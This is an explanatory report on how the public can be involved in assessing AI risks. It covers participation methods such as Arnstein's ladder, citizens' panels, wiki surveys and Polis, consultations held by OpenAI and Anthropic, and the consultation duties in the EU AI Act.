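| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Managers pick two patients for a committee that can outvote them |
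| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Patients fill in a survey, which managers may ignore |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | A poster announces the chatbot |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Managers treat objections as anxiety and offer a class on trusting technology |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Patients sign a letter of support without learning what the chatbot does |

Arnstein called surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings a "window-dressing ritual" when officials offer nothing else, because the officials don't have to act on what they hear.

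The choice of method doesn't determine which rung of Arnstein's ladder a process reaches. A panel of patients has much more power if the clinic has promised to follow its verdict than if the clinic has promised only to read it. The ladder leaves out how well informed the participants are and whether they are the people at risk. Arnstein acknowledged that it was a simplification, that there might be 150 rungs in the real world, and that views differ among both the powerful and the powerless.

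### Matching methods to stages

The table sets out five common methods. The sizes are rough.

| Method | Stage it suits best | Recruitment and size | Information supplied | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative survey | Judging acceptability | A sample that resembles the population, often about 1,000 | A few sentences | Answer fixed questions | Percentages |
| Open written consultation | Identifying harms, criticising planned mitigations | Anyone who responds, from dozens to over 10,000 | A published proposal | Write a response | A summary of responses |
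| Citizens' panel | Judging acceptability, choosing mitigations | A varied group, from about 12 to 100 | Briefing papers and several days with experts | Deliberate and agree on advice | A report with reasons |
| Community workshop | Identifying harms, designing mitigations | Invitations through local groups, about 10 to 40 | A demonstration and the plan for using the system | Explain how it would affect daily life | Accounts of likely harms, suggested changes |
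| Public testing | Finding failures before and after release | Volunteers or paid testers, from dozens to thousands | Access to the system and instructions | Try to make it fail | A log of failures |

A representative survey is a fairly cheap way to find out how common a view is. If half of 1,000 randomly chosen people accept a risk, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For a subgroup of 50, such as speakers of a minority language, it is about 14 points, so the results are less precise for small groups, which may face the most risk.

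People may also answer a survey without knowing what their options are. Arnstein described surveys in which poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists, though most didn't know free health insurance was also possible. The clinic would repeat this mistake if it asked patients whether they wanted a chatbot without mentioning that the same money could pay a nurse to answer the phone some evenings.

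An open written consultation lets people raise points the organiser didn't think to ask about. The British government's consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in 2025, drew more than 11,500 responses. But respondents select themselves. A trade association has staff to write its response, while a cleaner on night shifts probably never hears about the consultation. A campaign can also submit thousands of copies of one letter. An organiser should therefore read the responses for new harms and good arguments, not count them as votes.

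Workshops with a particular community can correct an organiser's assumptions. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where planners thought poor residents needed lessons in consumer skills because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that these shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners and residents agreed to replace the lessons with new sources of credit. This was only consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, but it changed the plan because the planners listened.

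A workshop of 20 people can't show how common a problem is, and whoever sends the invitations decides who counts as affected. Fixdal (1997), in *Consensus conferences as ‘extended peer groups’*, noted that it is unclear how to define the affected public. At the clinic, the affected public includes the patients who would use the chatbot and the nurses who would deal with its mistakes. It also includes the baby whose mother asks the chatbot about a fever, and somebody needs to speak on the baby's behalf.

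In public testing, people who didn't build a system try to make it fail. Patients might misspell a medicine's name, switch languages mid-sentence or describe pain in words that aren't in textbooks. In 2023, more than 2,000 people tested chatbots this way at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

The main weakness of a failure log is that it doesn't show how often ordinary patients would get unsafe answers. If testers get 60 unsafe answers in 2,000 attempts, their rate is 3%, but they were trying to provoke unsafe answers, so the rate among ordinary patients could be much lower. To estimate that rate, the clinic would need a nurse to grade the answers to a sample of ordinary questions.

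### Denmark's consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up in 1986, developed an influential form of citizens' panel called the consensus conference. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, describes the procedure:

1. The organisers recruit 14 to 16 citizens from different backgrounds and a planning committee of about six to eight experts.
2. A writer, often a science journalist, prepares a briefing, which the committee approves.
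3. At preparatory meetings, the citizens write their own questions and choose experts from the committee's suggestions.
4. The experts answer the questions in public.
5. The citizens write down their common opinions in a final document, which the organisers send to interested parties.

The encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences* adds that the citizens withdraw with a facilitator to write their recommendations, often working into the early hours. Times Higher Education reported that when Britain tried the method on plant biotechnology in 1994, 16 people spent two weekends preparing seven questions and then debated them with experts for three days.

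Because the citizens set the questions, they can challenge assumptions that experts take for granted. Blok studied a 2003 conference on environmental economics, including the practice of pricing nature. The panel questioned the economists' methods, and the experts who appeared included critics of those methods. Blok suggests that such events are also "expert dissent conferences", since they bring disagreements between experts into the open. A panel on medical chatbots could similarly ask why a developer counts an answer as safe if it is correct but too complicated for most patients to follow.

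Experts still influence what the citizens hear, because the planning committee approves the briefing and suggests the speakers. The panel's small size is another weakness. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly drawn panel of 15 has a 46% chance of including none of its members (0.95^15). Organisers can reserve seats for people who face particular risks, but the panel's makeup then no longer matches the population's.

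The conferences had some influence on Danish law. According to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*, one panel's opposition to mandatory blood tests for job applicants contributed to a ban in 1992. But the Board's reports often reached parliament too early or too late to matter. In one study, three-quarters of members of parliament knew about the conferences, and only 13% of those thought the conferences sometimes led to debates or other initiatives in parliament. On Arnstein's ladder, a panel that may advise but not decide counts as placation, which seems harsh for a process that helped change the law.

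The Board held more than 20 consensus conferences before the government dissolved it in 2011, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies. A private foundation has continued its work.

### Pairwise wiki surveys

A consensus conference takes days of each participant's time, while online methods take a few minutes and so can include many more people. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) describe one such method, the wiki survey, which they built into a free website called All Our Ideas. A wiki survey is a questionnaire that respondents help to write, as readers help to write Wikipedia.

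The organiser sets one question and supplies some initial statements, called seeds. Each respondent sees two statements and picks one or chooses "I can't decide". They can continue for as many pairs as they like. They can also add a statement, which enters the pool if the organiser approves it. The site more often shows pairs that have few votes, so that new statements can catch up.

New York City's government used the site in 2010 to collect ideas for its environmental plan, starting with 25 seed ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and suggested 464 ideas, of which officials accepted 244. Respondents wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. They weren't a random sample, so the scores describe their preferences and not those of New Yorkers in general.

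A statement's score estimates the chance, out of 100, that it would beat a randomly chosen other statement for a randomly chosen respondent. The website calculates a quick version as it goes along:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

A high score means little until a statement has many votes. A statement with no votes scores 50. One with 30 wins and 10 losses scores 74 (31/42), while a new one with three wins and no losses scores 80 (4/5).

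The quick version also gives someone who casts 100 votes 100 times the influence of someone who casts one, and it counts a win the same whether the losing statement is popular or unpopular. Salganik and Levy's full method corrects both problems. It estimates a number, θ, for how much each respondent values each statement. If the respondent never saw the statement, the estimate relies more on other people's votes. The chance that a respondent prefers statement A to statement B is then Φ(θ for A − θ for B), where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. A statement's score is 100 times the average of these probabilities over all respondents and all other statements. The calculation takes hours. In the two cases Salganik and Levy studied, its results correlated at about 0.95 with the quick scores.

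These scores suit an organisation that has to decide which of many possible harms to investigate first. They don't show whether a risk is acceptable. If patients fear wrong doses slightly more than leaked records, leaked records can score low even though every patient finds them intolerable. Scores also depend on the rest of the pool, since a statement scores higher when the others worry people less.

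The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) applied the method to AI with a representative sample, which New York had lacked. Over two weeks, 1,000 American adults voted on what mattered most for keeping the public safe from AI by choosing between pairs of statements, drawn from 92 seed statements and 44 submitted by participants. Six participants later discussed their concerns with OpenAI. The organisers set moderation rules in advance and removed statements they considered impossible to act on, such as one saying that humanity shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. That rule is defensible for choosing which risks to test for, but in a decision about whether to go ahead with a system, it would exclude the view that the system shouldn't go ahead.

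### Polis

Polis is open-source software for finding statements that people with different views agree on. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass" (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). They can add statements but can't reply to other people's, which makes it harder to drag a conversation off topic. In a Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the software found one group for the company and one against it, but both wanted drivers to have liability insurance.

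The software finds such groups in several steps:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills each gap with the statement's average and leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.
2. It uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which the votes differ most, and places each participant on a two-dimensional map.
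3. It moves people who voted on few statements away from the centre, where the averages would otherwise hold them. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far out (√(100/25)).
4. It sorts people who are close together on the map into between two and five groups, and picks the number that separates them best.

For each statement, the software then calculates (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) in every group, counting passes as votes, and multiplies the results. The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes yet a value of one half. Small and colleagues call the product "group-aware consensus", while the later paper *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls it "group-informed consensus".

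Suppose 200 patients vote on statements about the clinic's chatbot, and Polis sorts them into a group of 150 and a group of 50. Every patient votes on whether the chatbot should answer questions at night, when no nurse is on duty, and whether it should refer every question about doses to the clinic.

| Statement | Agree in group of 150 | Agree in group of 50 | Overall support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
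| Answer at night | 135 | 10 | 72.5% | 136/152 × 11/52 ≈ 0.19 |
| Refer questions about doses | 90 | 30 | 60% | 91/152 × 31/52 ≈ 0.36 |

The night service has more support overall, but referring questions about doses scores almost twice as high because most people in both groups agree with it. Multiplying the two groups' scores gives the smaller group a lot of influence, since a score near zero in either group makes the product low.

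This protects minorities that vote differently from the majority, but not necessarily the people most at risk. Suppose 20 of the patients speak a language the chatbot handles badly. All of them oppose referring questions about doses because the clinic's phone line doesn't serve their language either. If 15 of them are in the large group and five are in the small one, the statement can still score 0.36. The clinic would notice the problem only if it also compared votes by language.

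The scores are also hard to compare across conversations. A statement with 60% support in every group scores about 0.36 if there are two groups and 0.08 if there are five, and the number of groups is uncertain. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with a median of 332 participants and a median length of 11 days. The software starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrive. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. The software is also designed to pick at least two groups, even when people largely agree.

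In conversations that kept accepting new statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available. Polis is more likely to show statements that are new, that separate the groups or that people agree with. According to Gelauff, after ten votes a statement that everyone accepts is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everyone rejects, if they are otherwise alike. (A software error removed this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026.) The weighting helps in a search for common ground, but it is risky in a search for harms, because a warning that is true for only a few people could soon stop appearing.

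As an alternative, *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes choosing a small set of statements that together represent all participants fairly. This seems better suited to identifying harms, because the set could include a danger that matters to only one group. Gelauff advises organisers to do their own analysis after voting closes.

People voting on Polis don't discuss anything and may receive little information, so the vote isn't deliberation. Organisers can add a discussion afterwards. In December 2024 the Taiwanese project vTaiwan collected votes from 104 people on Polis and used the results to guide a workshop in Taipei three days later, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). The 44 people at the workshop had selected themselves, which is also a problem with open consultations.

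### Who sets the question?

With any of these methods, the organiser can limit the discussion to improving a product, without asking whether anyone needs it. *Participatory AI?* (Young, 2025) contrasts community-led research, which gives affected people more power over a project's goals, with participatory design, which now often serves to improve an existing product. Participatory design began in Scandinavian labour movements in the 1970s to give workers more power, but much of it has moved away from that aim.

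At the clinic, a participatory design project might ask patients to try the chatbot and suggest clearer wording. A community-led project might start with a patients' group asking why people go without advice between visits. If the group finds that phone calls cost too much, a free phone line might help more than a chatbot.

Each approach has drawbacks. Community-led work depends on long relationships and tends to produce small systems for one place, so it is hard to apply to a product used worldwide. Participatory design fits more easily into a company's work, but it often overlooks affected people who aren't users. Young is also wary of panels that represent the general public, because people with little at stake can dilute the concerns of those with the most to lose.

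Young would start with the people most likely to be harmed and argues that the changes they ask for also protect everyone else. This is often true, but if a few patients need a nurse to check every answer, all the others have to wait longer. The people at greatest risk can best identify harms, but a wider group should help decide who bears the burden of preventing them.

### Purpose, payment and harm to participants

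Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups. Its *Guidance for Inclusive AI* lists questions for companies to settle before they recruit participants. The questions cover the purpose of the exercise, who chooses the participants, how far participants can affect the result (including whether they can veto the product), and whether they can withdraw their contributions afterwards. However, because these are only questions, a company could answer "no" to most of them and still say it had used the guidance.

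Payment affects who can take part. Partnership on AI suggests budgeting for participants' time, travel, childcare, interpreters and internet data. Without this funding, a workshop is likely to attract mainly people who have free time and speak the organiser's language.

Taking part can also do harm. Partnership on AI warns that people may feel pressure to praise a product, that companies may use their presence as publicity, and that repeatedly describing painful experiences wears people out. It advises companies to read existing research first, so they don't ask people to explain harms that are already documented. It also argues that companies shouldn't ask people to help improve a product that will be used against them. Partnership on AI lists having outsiders look for failures in a prototype as a separate purpose. In those projects, the people who report the worst problems may need protection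 from retaliation.

The clinic's patients depend on it for treatment, so some may hesitate to criticise its plans. The clinic could ask an independent patients' group to run the sessions and pass on comments without names. It could also promise that nothing anyone says will affect their care.

It would also have to keep the panel's cost in proportion to the chatbot's. Paying 15 people $15 a day for four days would cost $900, or two and a half months of the chatbot's fees with Fable 5.2, not counting travel or interpreters. Several clinics with similar patients could share one panel, and each could then hold an afternoon workshop on how its own patients differ.

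## What have public consultations on AI found and changed?

Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have run, funded or taken part in several large consultations, most with about 1,000 people. The organisers of one wanted to help OpenAI decide which risks to test for. In others, participants proposed or judged rules for how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic's recent surveys measure what people think about AI in general, which can show a developer that people are worried but not what to do about it.

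### A public ranking of risks for OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the 2023 wiki survey on AI safety described in the previous section, with funding from the organisation One Project. According to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the foundation provided the voting website, and The GovLab, a research centre, contributed expertise on public participation. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would meet some of the participants, consider the findings and respond to them, but it didn't promise to follow them.

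The 1,000 participants matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The statement they ranked highest (67 out of 100) was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". The next four statements were about sufficient regulation (66), controls against hate speech, violence and false information (64), using AI to help people and not hurt them (64), and preventing subversive uses (63).

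Participants had written all five of these statements, though they wrote only 44 of the 136 in the pool. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%. The organisers' list had clearly missed something, even if it was only the way people worded their concerns. Some of the winning statements also combined several popular ideas, so a voter who cared about any one of those ideas had a reason to choose the statement.

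The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance scored highest on average, ahead of every category of specific risk. Misuse was the highest-scoring risk, and worries about too much regulation came last. Pairwise votes only rank statements against each other, so they can't support the Collective Intelligence Project's conclusion that people "categorically reject" a Wild West approach to AI.

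This result fit poorly with the exercise's aim of choosing risks for OpenAI to test, because testing a model can show whether it helps people write scams but not whether its developer is well supervised. The organisers therefore widened their recommendations beyond testing.

Six volunteers then met OpenAI. One, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes, and worried that it would stop people forming their own opinions. She could already see this happening to herself. Another feared that governments would come to rely on AI for so many decisions that people would lose control over their lives. A third had just learned that chatbots don't generally update their weights from conversations, which meant he couldn't teach one new traits by talking to it.

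The project's report recommended that companies monitor the effects of models after release, develop tests for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use models, explain the technology in plain language, and create lasting forums for public input. A page on OpenAI's forum, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, was more specific, saying that the ranking would "inform model evaluations and release criteria".

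In its published response, OpenAI named no test or release rule that it would change. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, and pointed out that its report on GPT-4 already discussed the problem. That report came out in March 2023, three months before the vote, so OpenAI had already identified the public's top concern. The company also mentioned its existing work on AI literacy, its network of outside testers and a new grant programme.

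OpenAI later took several steps that resemble the recommendations. In 2024 it began publishing reports on accounts it had banned for misuse. In March 2025 it released research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. That September it published a large study of what people use ChatGPT for, and in October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

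The overlap is only partial, since the participants worried mainly about trusting wrong answers and losing the ability to think critically, and a test of emotional reliance measures neither. The consultation may have contributed, but the overlap doesn't prove that it did, because OpenAI had other reasons to act, including reports that chatbots had harmed vulnerable users.

### Letting the public write a chatbot's rules

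Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a more direct method, in which members of the public supplied the principles Anthropic used to train a small model. Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, which uses a list of written principles called a constitution. A model gives two answers to the same prompt, another model picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes answers like it more likely. Anthropic's staff had compiled Claude's constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

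*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a consultation with 1,002 participants who resembled the adult US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI. In trial runs without this filter, participants had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the exercise manageable but excluded people who had never heard of chatbots and might still be affected by them.

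Participants voted on the Polis website on how an AI chatbot should behave. They could add statements of their own after voting on 30, or on all of them if there were fewer. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is the number of votes per statement.) The researchers then turned the votes into a constitution:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.
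2. They ranked these by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies the levels of agreement in the different opinion groups. Polis had found two groups. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, which takes roughly 85% agreement in both groups (0.85² ≈ 0.72).
3. They merged statements that made similar points.
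4. They reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

The researchers chose the number 95 because they knew their training method worked with a constitution of about that length, not because of public opinion. A lower cut-off would have let in more disputed ideas. The selection left out both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about them. Developers most need to know what the public wants when values conflict in this way. The researchers also didn't ask participants which principle should take priority when two conflict, so that was left to the model.

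About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand, and it included consideration for people with disabilities. It also described what the AI should do more often than Anthropic's version, which concentrated on what the AI should avoid.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The table gives their scores. The last two rows are Elo ratings relative to an existing Claude model, based on human raters' comparisons of the models' answers.

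| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The gap in harmlessness is barely statistically significant, and the paper labels this measure inconsistently. If a higher score means safer, as its text implies, raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's earlier account of the experiment, reported no significant difference.

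The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, including disability, age and race. But its answers to opinion-poll questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. None of the tests directly measured how well either model followed its constitution.

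Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) reported that the company had added a principle from the public consultation to Claude's constitution, under which the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic credited the addition with reducing stereotypes in the model's answers. It had published most of the other principles in May 2023, before the consultation.

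This effect is real, and Anthropic documented it itself, but it is small. The company took one principle from the public's constitution and left its own largely unchanged. *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports that the company has since moved away from its 2023 constitution in favour of a document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and relies more on Claude's judgement. This makes it harder to trace any single rule from the public to Claude's behaviour.

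### Recursive Public

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of involving the public in decisions about AI. One team brought together the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the research organisation AI Objectives Institute. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's pilot, in which the results of one discussion were meant to set the agenda for the next.

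The team recruited 528 people for an international group, 327 for a youth group and 212 in Taiwan, although its report also says that "700+" took part in the online consultations. The team found participants through social media, newsletters and personal contacts, so they weren't a representative sample of any population. In the international group, 52% lived in the UK, 52% worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men.

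The international group discussed priorities for governing AI. Of its 389 statements, 307 had at least 70% agreement and 171 had at least 90%. Many of these were hard to oppose, such as a call for education about the benefits and limitations of generative AI (77 for, 3 against). Participants also wanted regulators to consider AI's energy use, and supported a permanent international forum but not a world government.

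The youth and Taiwanese groups considered a harder question, whether an AI's answers about matters such as women's rights should change with the local culture or law. Among the young people, only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement. Devine and colleagues infer that people agree on broad priorities but may agree less on narrower decisions.

Their figures only partly support this. In Taiwan, 43 of 75 statements on the same question reached 70% agreement, so the narrow topic can't be the whole explanation. The count also leaves out statements that most people rejected. Of the young people who took a side, 79% opposed giving different answers on women's rights in different countries, and 72% opposed having ChatGPT follow laws that violate human rights, but 58% thought its answers in very religious countries should reflect local traditions. These young people seem to have accepted some adaptation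 to local culture as long as it didn't override rights. That is more useful to a developer than a report that they disagreed.

No decision depended on the pilot. The team sent its results to OpenAI but acknowledged that it lacked the firm link to a decision-maker that vTaiwan had traditionally had with Taiwan's parliament. It recommended connecting future discussions to outcomes that matter to participants.

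Other teams in the programme looked at how to treat minorities with strong views. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* describes sessions in which a few people always objected to any restriction on what an AI assistant could answer. A majority vote produced rules that these participants strongly opposed, so several teams looked for proposals with support across opposing groups. After the grants ended, OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team to develop a way to use public input in training its models.

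### How OpenAI used the public's views on its own rules

OpenAI sets rules for its models' behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. In early 2025 the company was running trials of public input with about 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. That August it published the results of a fuller exercise with roughly 1,000 participants from 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

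For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants hadn't read. *Collective alignment* reports that participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

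The 80% figure probably overstates how closely the Model Spec matches participants' views. It probably counts pairs of answers, in which case random rankings would agree half the time. The model was also trained on human preference data, which might have led it to agree with participants on some questions where the written rules were vague. OpenAI acknowledged that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

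Researchers and an AI model then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' views. OpenAI adopted some of these, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to chatbots, gives examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants wanted it to allow more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed that decision pending more research.

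OpenAI had a good reason to hesitate over tailored political messages. Someone who ranks four answers to one request judges whether a message is useful to the person who asked for it, and has no reason to think about a campaign sending a million of them. But OpenAI could have explained the danger to the participants and asked again. It admitted it hadn't checked its final proposals with them. It also said in advance that public input was less likely to change the highest-ranking rules, which apply across all its products.

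This exercise therefore affected the company's rules, mostly where the public wanted something the company could accept anyway. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in the method. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey that covers several such experiments, concludes that developers have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have "meaningfully adopted" them. One disability principle and a clarification about political content are consistent with that conclusion.

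### Anthropic's surveys and its promise to report

Anthropic's recent consultations are much larger. Anthropic (2026) paid the polling company YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about their hopes and fears for AI and who should control it. The survey ran in November and December 2025 as part of a series called the Anthropic Public Record.

Nearly half of respondents (48%) put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). The percentages for fears include everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so they measure how widespread a fear is but not how strong. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all.

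The fear of dependence matches the winning statement from 2023, even though the two exercises used different methods. But people who worry about dependence tend to be less dependent on AI themselves. About a fifth of them said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried.

The survey is also better evidence than the 2023 ranking that Americans want regulation, because respondents answered a direct question about it. It found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. When people chose the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, 47%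 included making companies legally liable for harm and 27% slowing development for safety.

With a sample this size, the national margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points. That precision adds little to a risk assessment, because a company would respond the same way if 60% feared job loss instead of 64%. The survey also can't show which jobs a particular model threatens or what would help the people who hold them. The large sample is more useful for comparing states, although the margin of error for the states with the smallest samples is still about 9 points.

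Anthropic has also collected the views of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages with Anthropic Interviewer, its tool for in-depth interviews. Job loss and dependence were among the main fears here too. Teachers and other educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had seen people's thinking skills decline, presumably their students'. Assessors could follow this up by testing students with and without AI. But everyone interviewed already used Claude, so the project doesn't represent people who avoid AI or can't get it, no matter how many users take part.

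Anthropic described its policy proposals on safety testing, government powers to block dangerous models and support for workers as "relevant to these findings". It didn't say that the survey had changed any of these proposals, altered a model or delayed a release. The company may have reached the same views as the public independently.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* invited the public to send in difficult questions about AI. The company promised to "publicly track and report the specific actions" it takes in response and to be clear about where it might fall short. Such reporting would fill the main gap in most earlier exercises, whose participants couldn't easily find out what became of their advice. The announcement doesn't say when the first report will appear or who will judge whether an action answers a question. For example, Anthropic could respond to a question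 about job losses by funding research when the person who asked wanted it to sell fewer products that replace workers.

### Consultations beyond the companies

The Collective Intelligence Project has run its own series, Global Dialogues, since 2024. Each round asks about 1,000 people from more than 60 countries for their views on AI. The series reaches many countries that the American exercises missed, but it takes place online, so it leaves out people without internet access. Like Anthropic's surveys, it mainly measures opinion.

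Public testing produces evidence that an assessor can use more directly than a survey's percentage of worried people. In late 2024 a Singapore government agency and the non-profit Humane Intelligence asked people from nine Asian countries, including specialists in language and culture, to look for cultural bias in four models. The testers recorded biased answers in regional languages as well as in English. A developer can rerun the prompts that caused these answers to check whether a new version still fails.

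Citizens' assemblies give people more time to learn and discuss, and governments organise many of them. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council, 60 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing AI and wrote recommendations for European leaders. Negotiators had agreed on the text of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to shape it.

Taiwan's digital ministry consulted the public while the government could still act on the advice. In March 2024, when scammers were using AI-generated videos of celebrities in online advertisements, the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together about 450 people for online discussions. Participants supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements and holding them responsible for scams. That July, the parliament passed an anti-fraud law that bound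 platforms to similar duties. Fraud was already a political priority, so Taiwan might have passed such a law without the consultation.

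## Does the law require consulting the people affected?

EU law mostly does not require consulting the people affected. The AI Act obliges companies and public bodies to tell people about certain uses of AI, but not to ask for their views. This corresponds to informing, the third rung of Arnstein's ladder. EU data protection law comes closer to requiring consultation, but with a large exception. The best-known instruments elsewhere are either voluntary or cover only government departments.

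### What the AI Act's articles leave out

An EU law opens with recitals, which give the reasons for its rules, followed by articles, which contain the rules and are the only binding part. Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues compared the AI Act's recitals with its articles in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*. They searched the 180 recitals for 15 terms, such as "stakeholder", "affected" and "consult", then read the 79 recitals without a match to check for anything the search had missed.

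Twelve recitals describe some form of participation by people who use an AI system or are subject to it. Most are about giving people information, and the articles generally contain matching duties. For example, employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Five go further than giving information, and the table sets each beside the article on the same subject.

| What the recital suggests | What the article contains |
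|---|---|
| Include diverse people in developing and using AI (27) | Training data must be representative (10) |
| Developers should involve experts and outside stakeholders, when relevant, in choosing how to reduce risks (65) | Developers must consider harm to children and other vulnerable groups (9) |
| Deployers could involve stakeholders in assessing effects on rights (96) | Deployers must assess the risks to affected groups (27) |
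| People take part in tests under real conditions (141) | Test subjects must give consent and have protection (60) |
| Stakeholders should help to draw up voluntary codes (165) | Voluntary codes may promote stakeholders' participation in design (95) |

Only Article 95 explicitly mentions stakeholder participation, and codes adopted under it are voluntary. Ullstein and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how they read the Act, but a different reading of a few recitals wouldn't matter much, because the text of Articles 9 and 27 contains no duty to consult.

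In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that would have required deployers, except small firms, to involve, as far as possible, representatives of the people likely to be affected and give them six weeks to respond. After negotiations with national governments, the final Act only suggests, in Recital 96, that deployers "could involve" such representatives. Connected by Data (2024), a British campaign group, reported concern that the final Act made public engagement optional for companies, many of which could also assess themselves.

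The Act still leaves many opportunities for consultation. Ullstein and colleagues found 29 passages setting out duties that outsiders could help an organisation fulfil. Under Article 9, for instance, the developer of a high-risk system must judge whether the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable. Affected people could contribute to that judgement, but the Act does not require the developer to consult them.

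### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, which reproduces the text, the process works as follows:

1. The deployer checks whether the duty applies. It covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, if they use AI for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a benefit. It also covers any company that uses AI to assess people's credit or to price life or health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.
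2. Before first using the system, the deployer describes how it will use it, for how long and how often, which groups the use is likely to affect, what harms they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.
3. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces these rules.
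4. It updates the assessment if any of this information changes.

A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the system's provider. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, most of which the public can search, but they do this after finishing the assessment.

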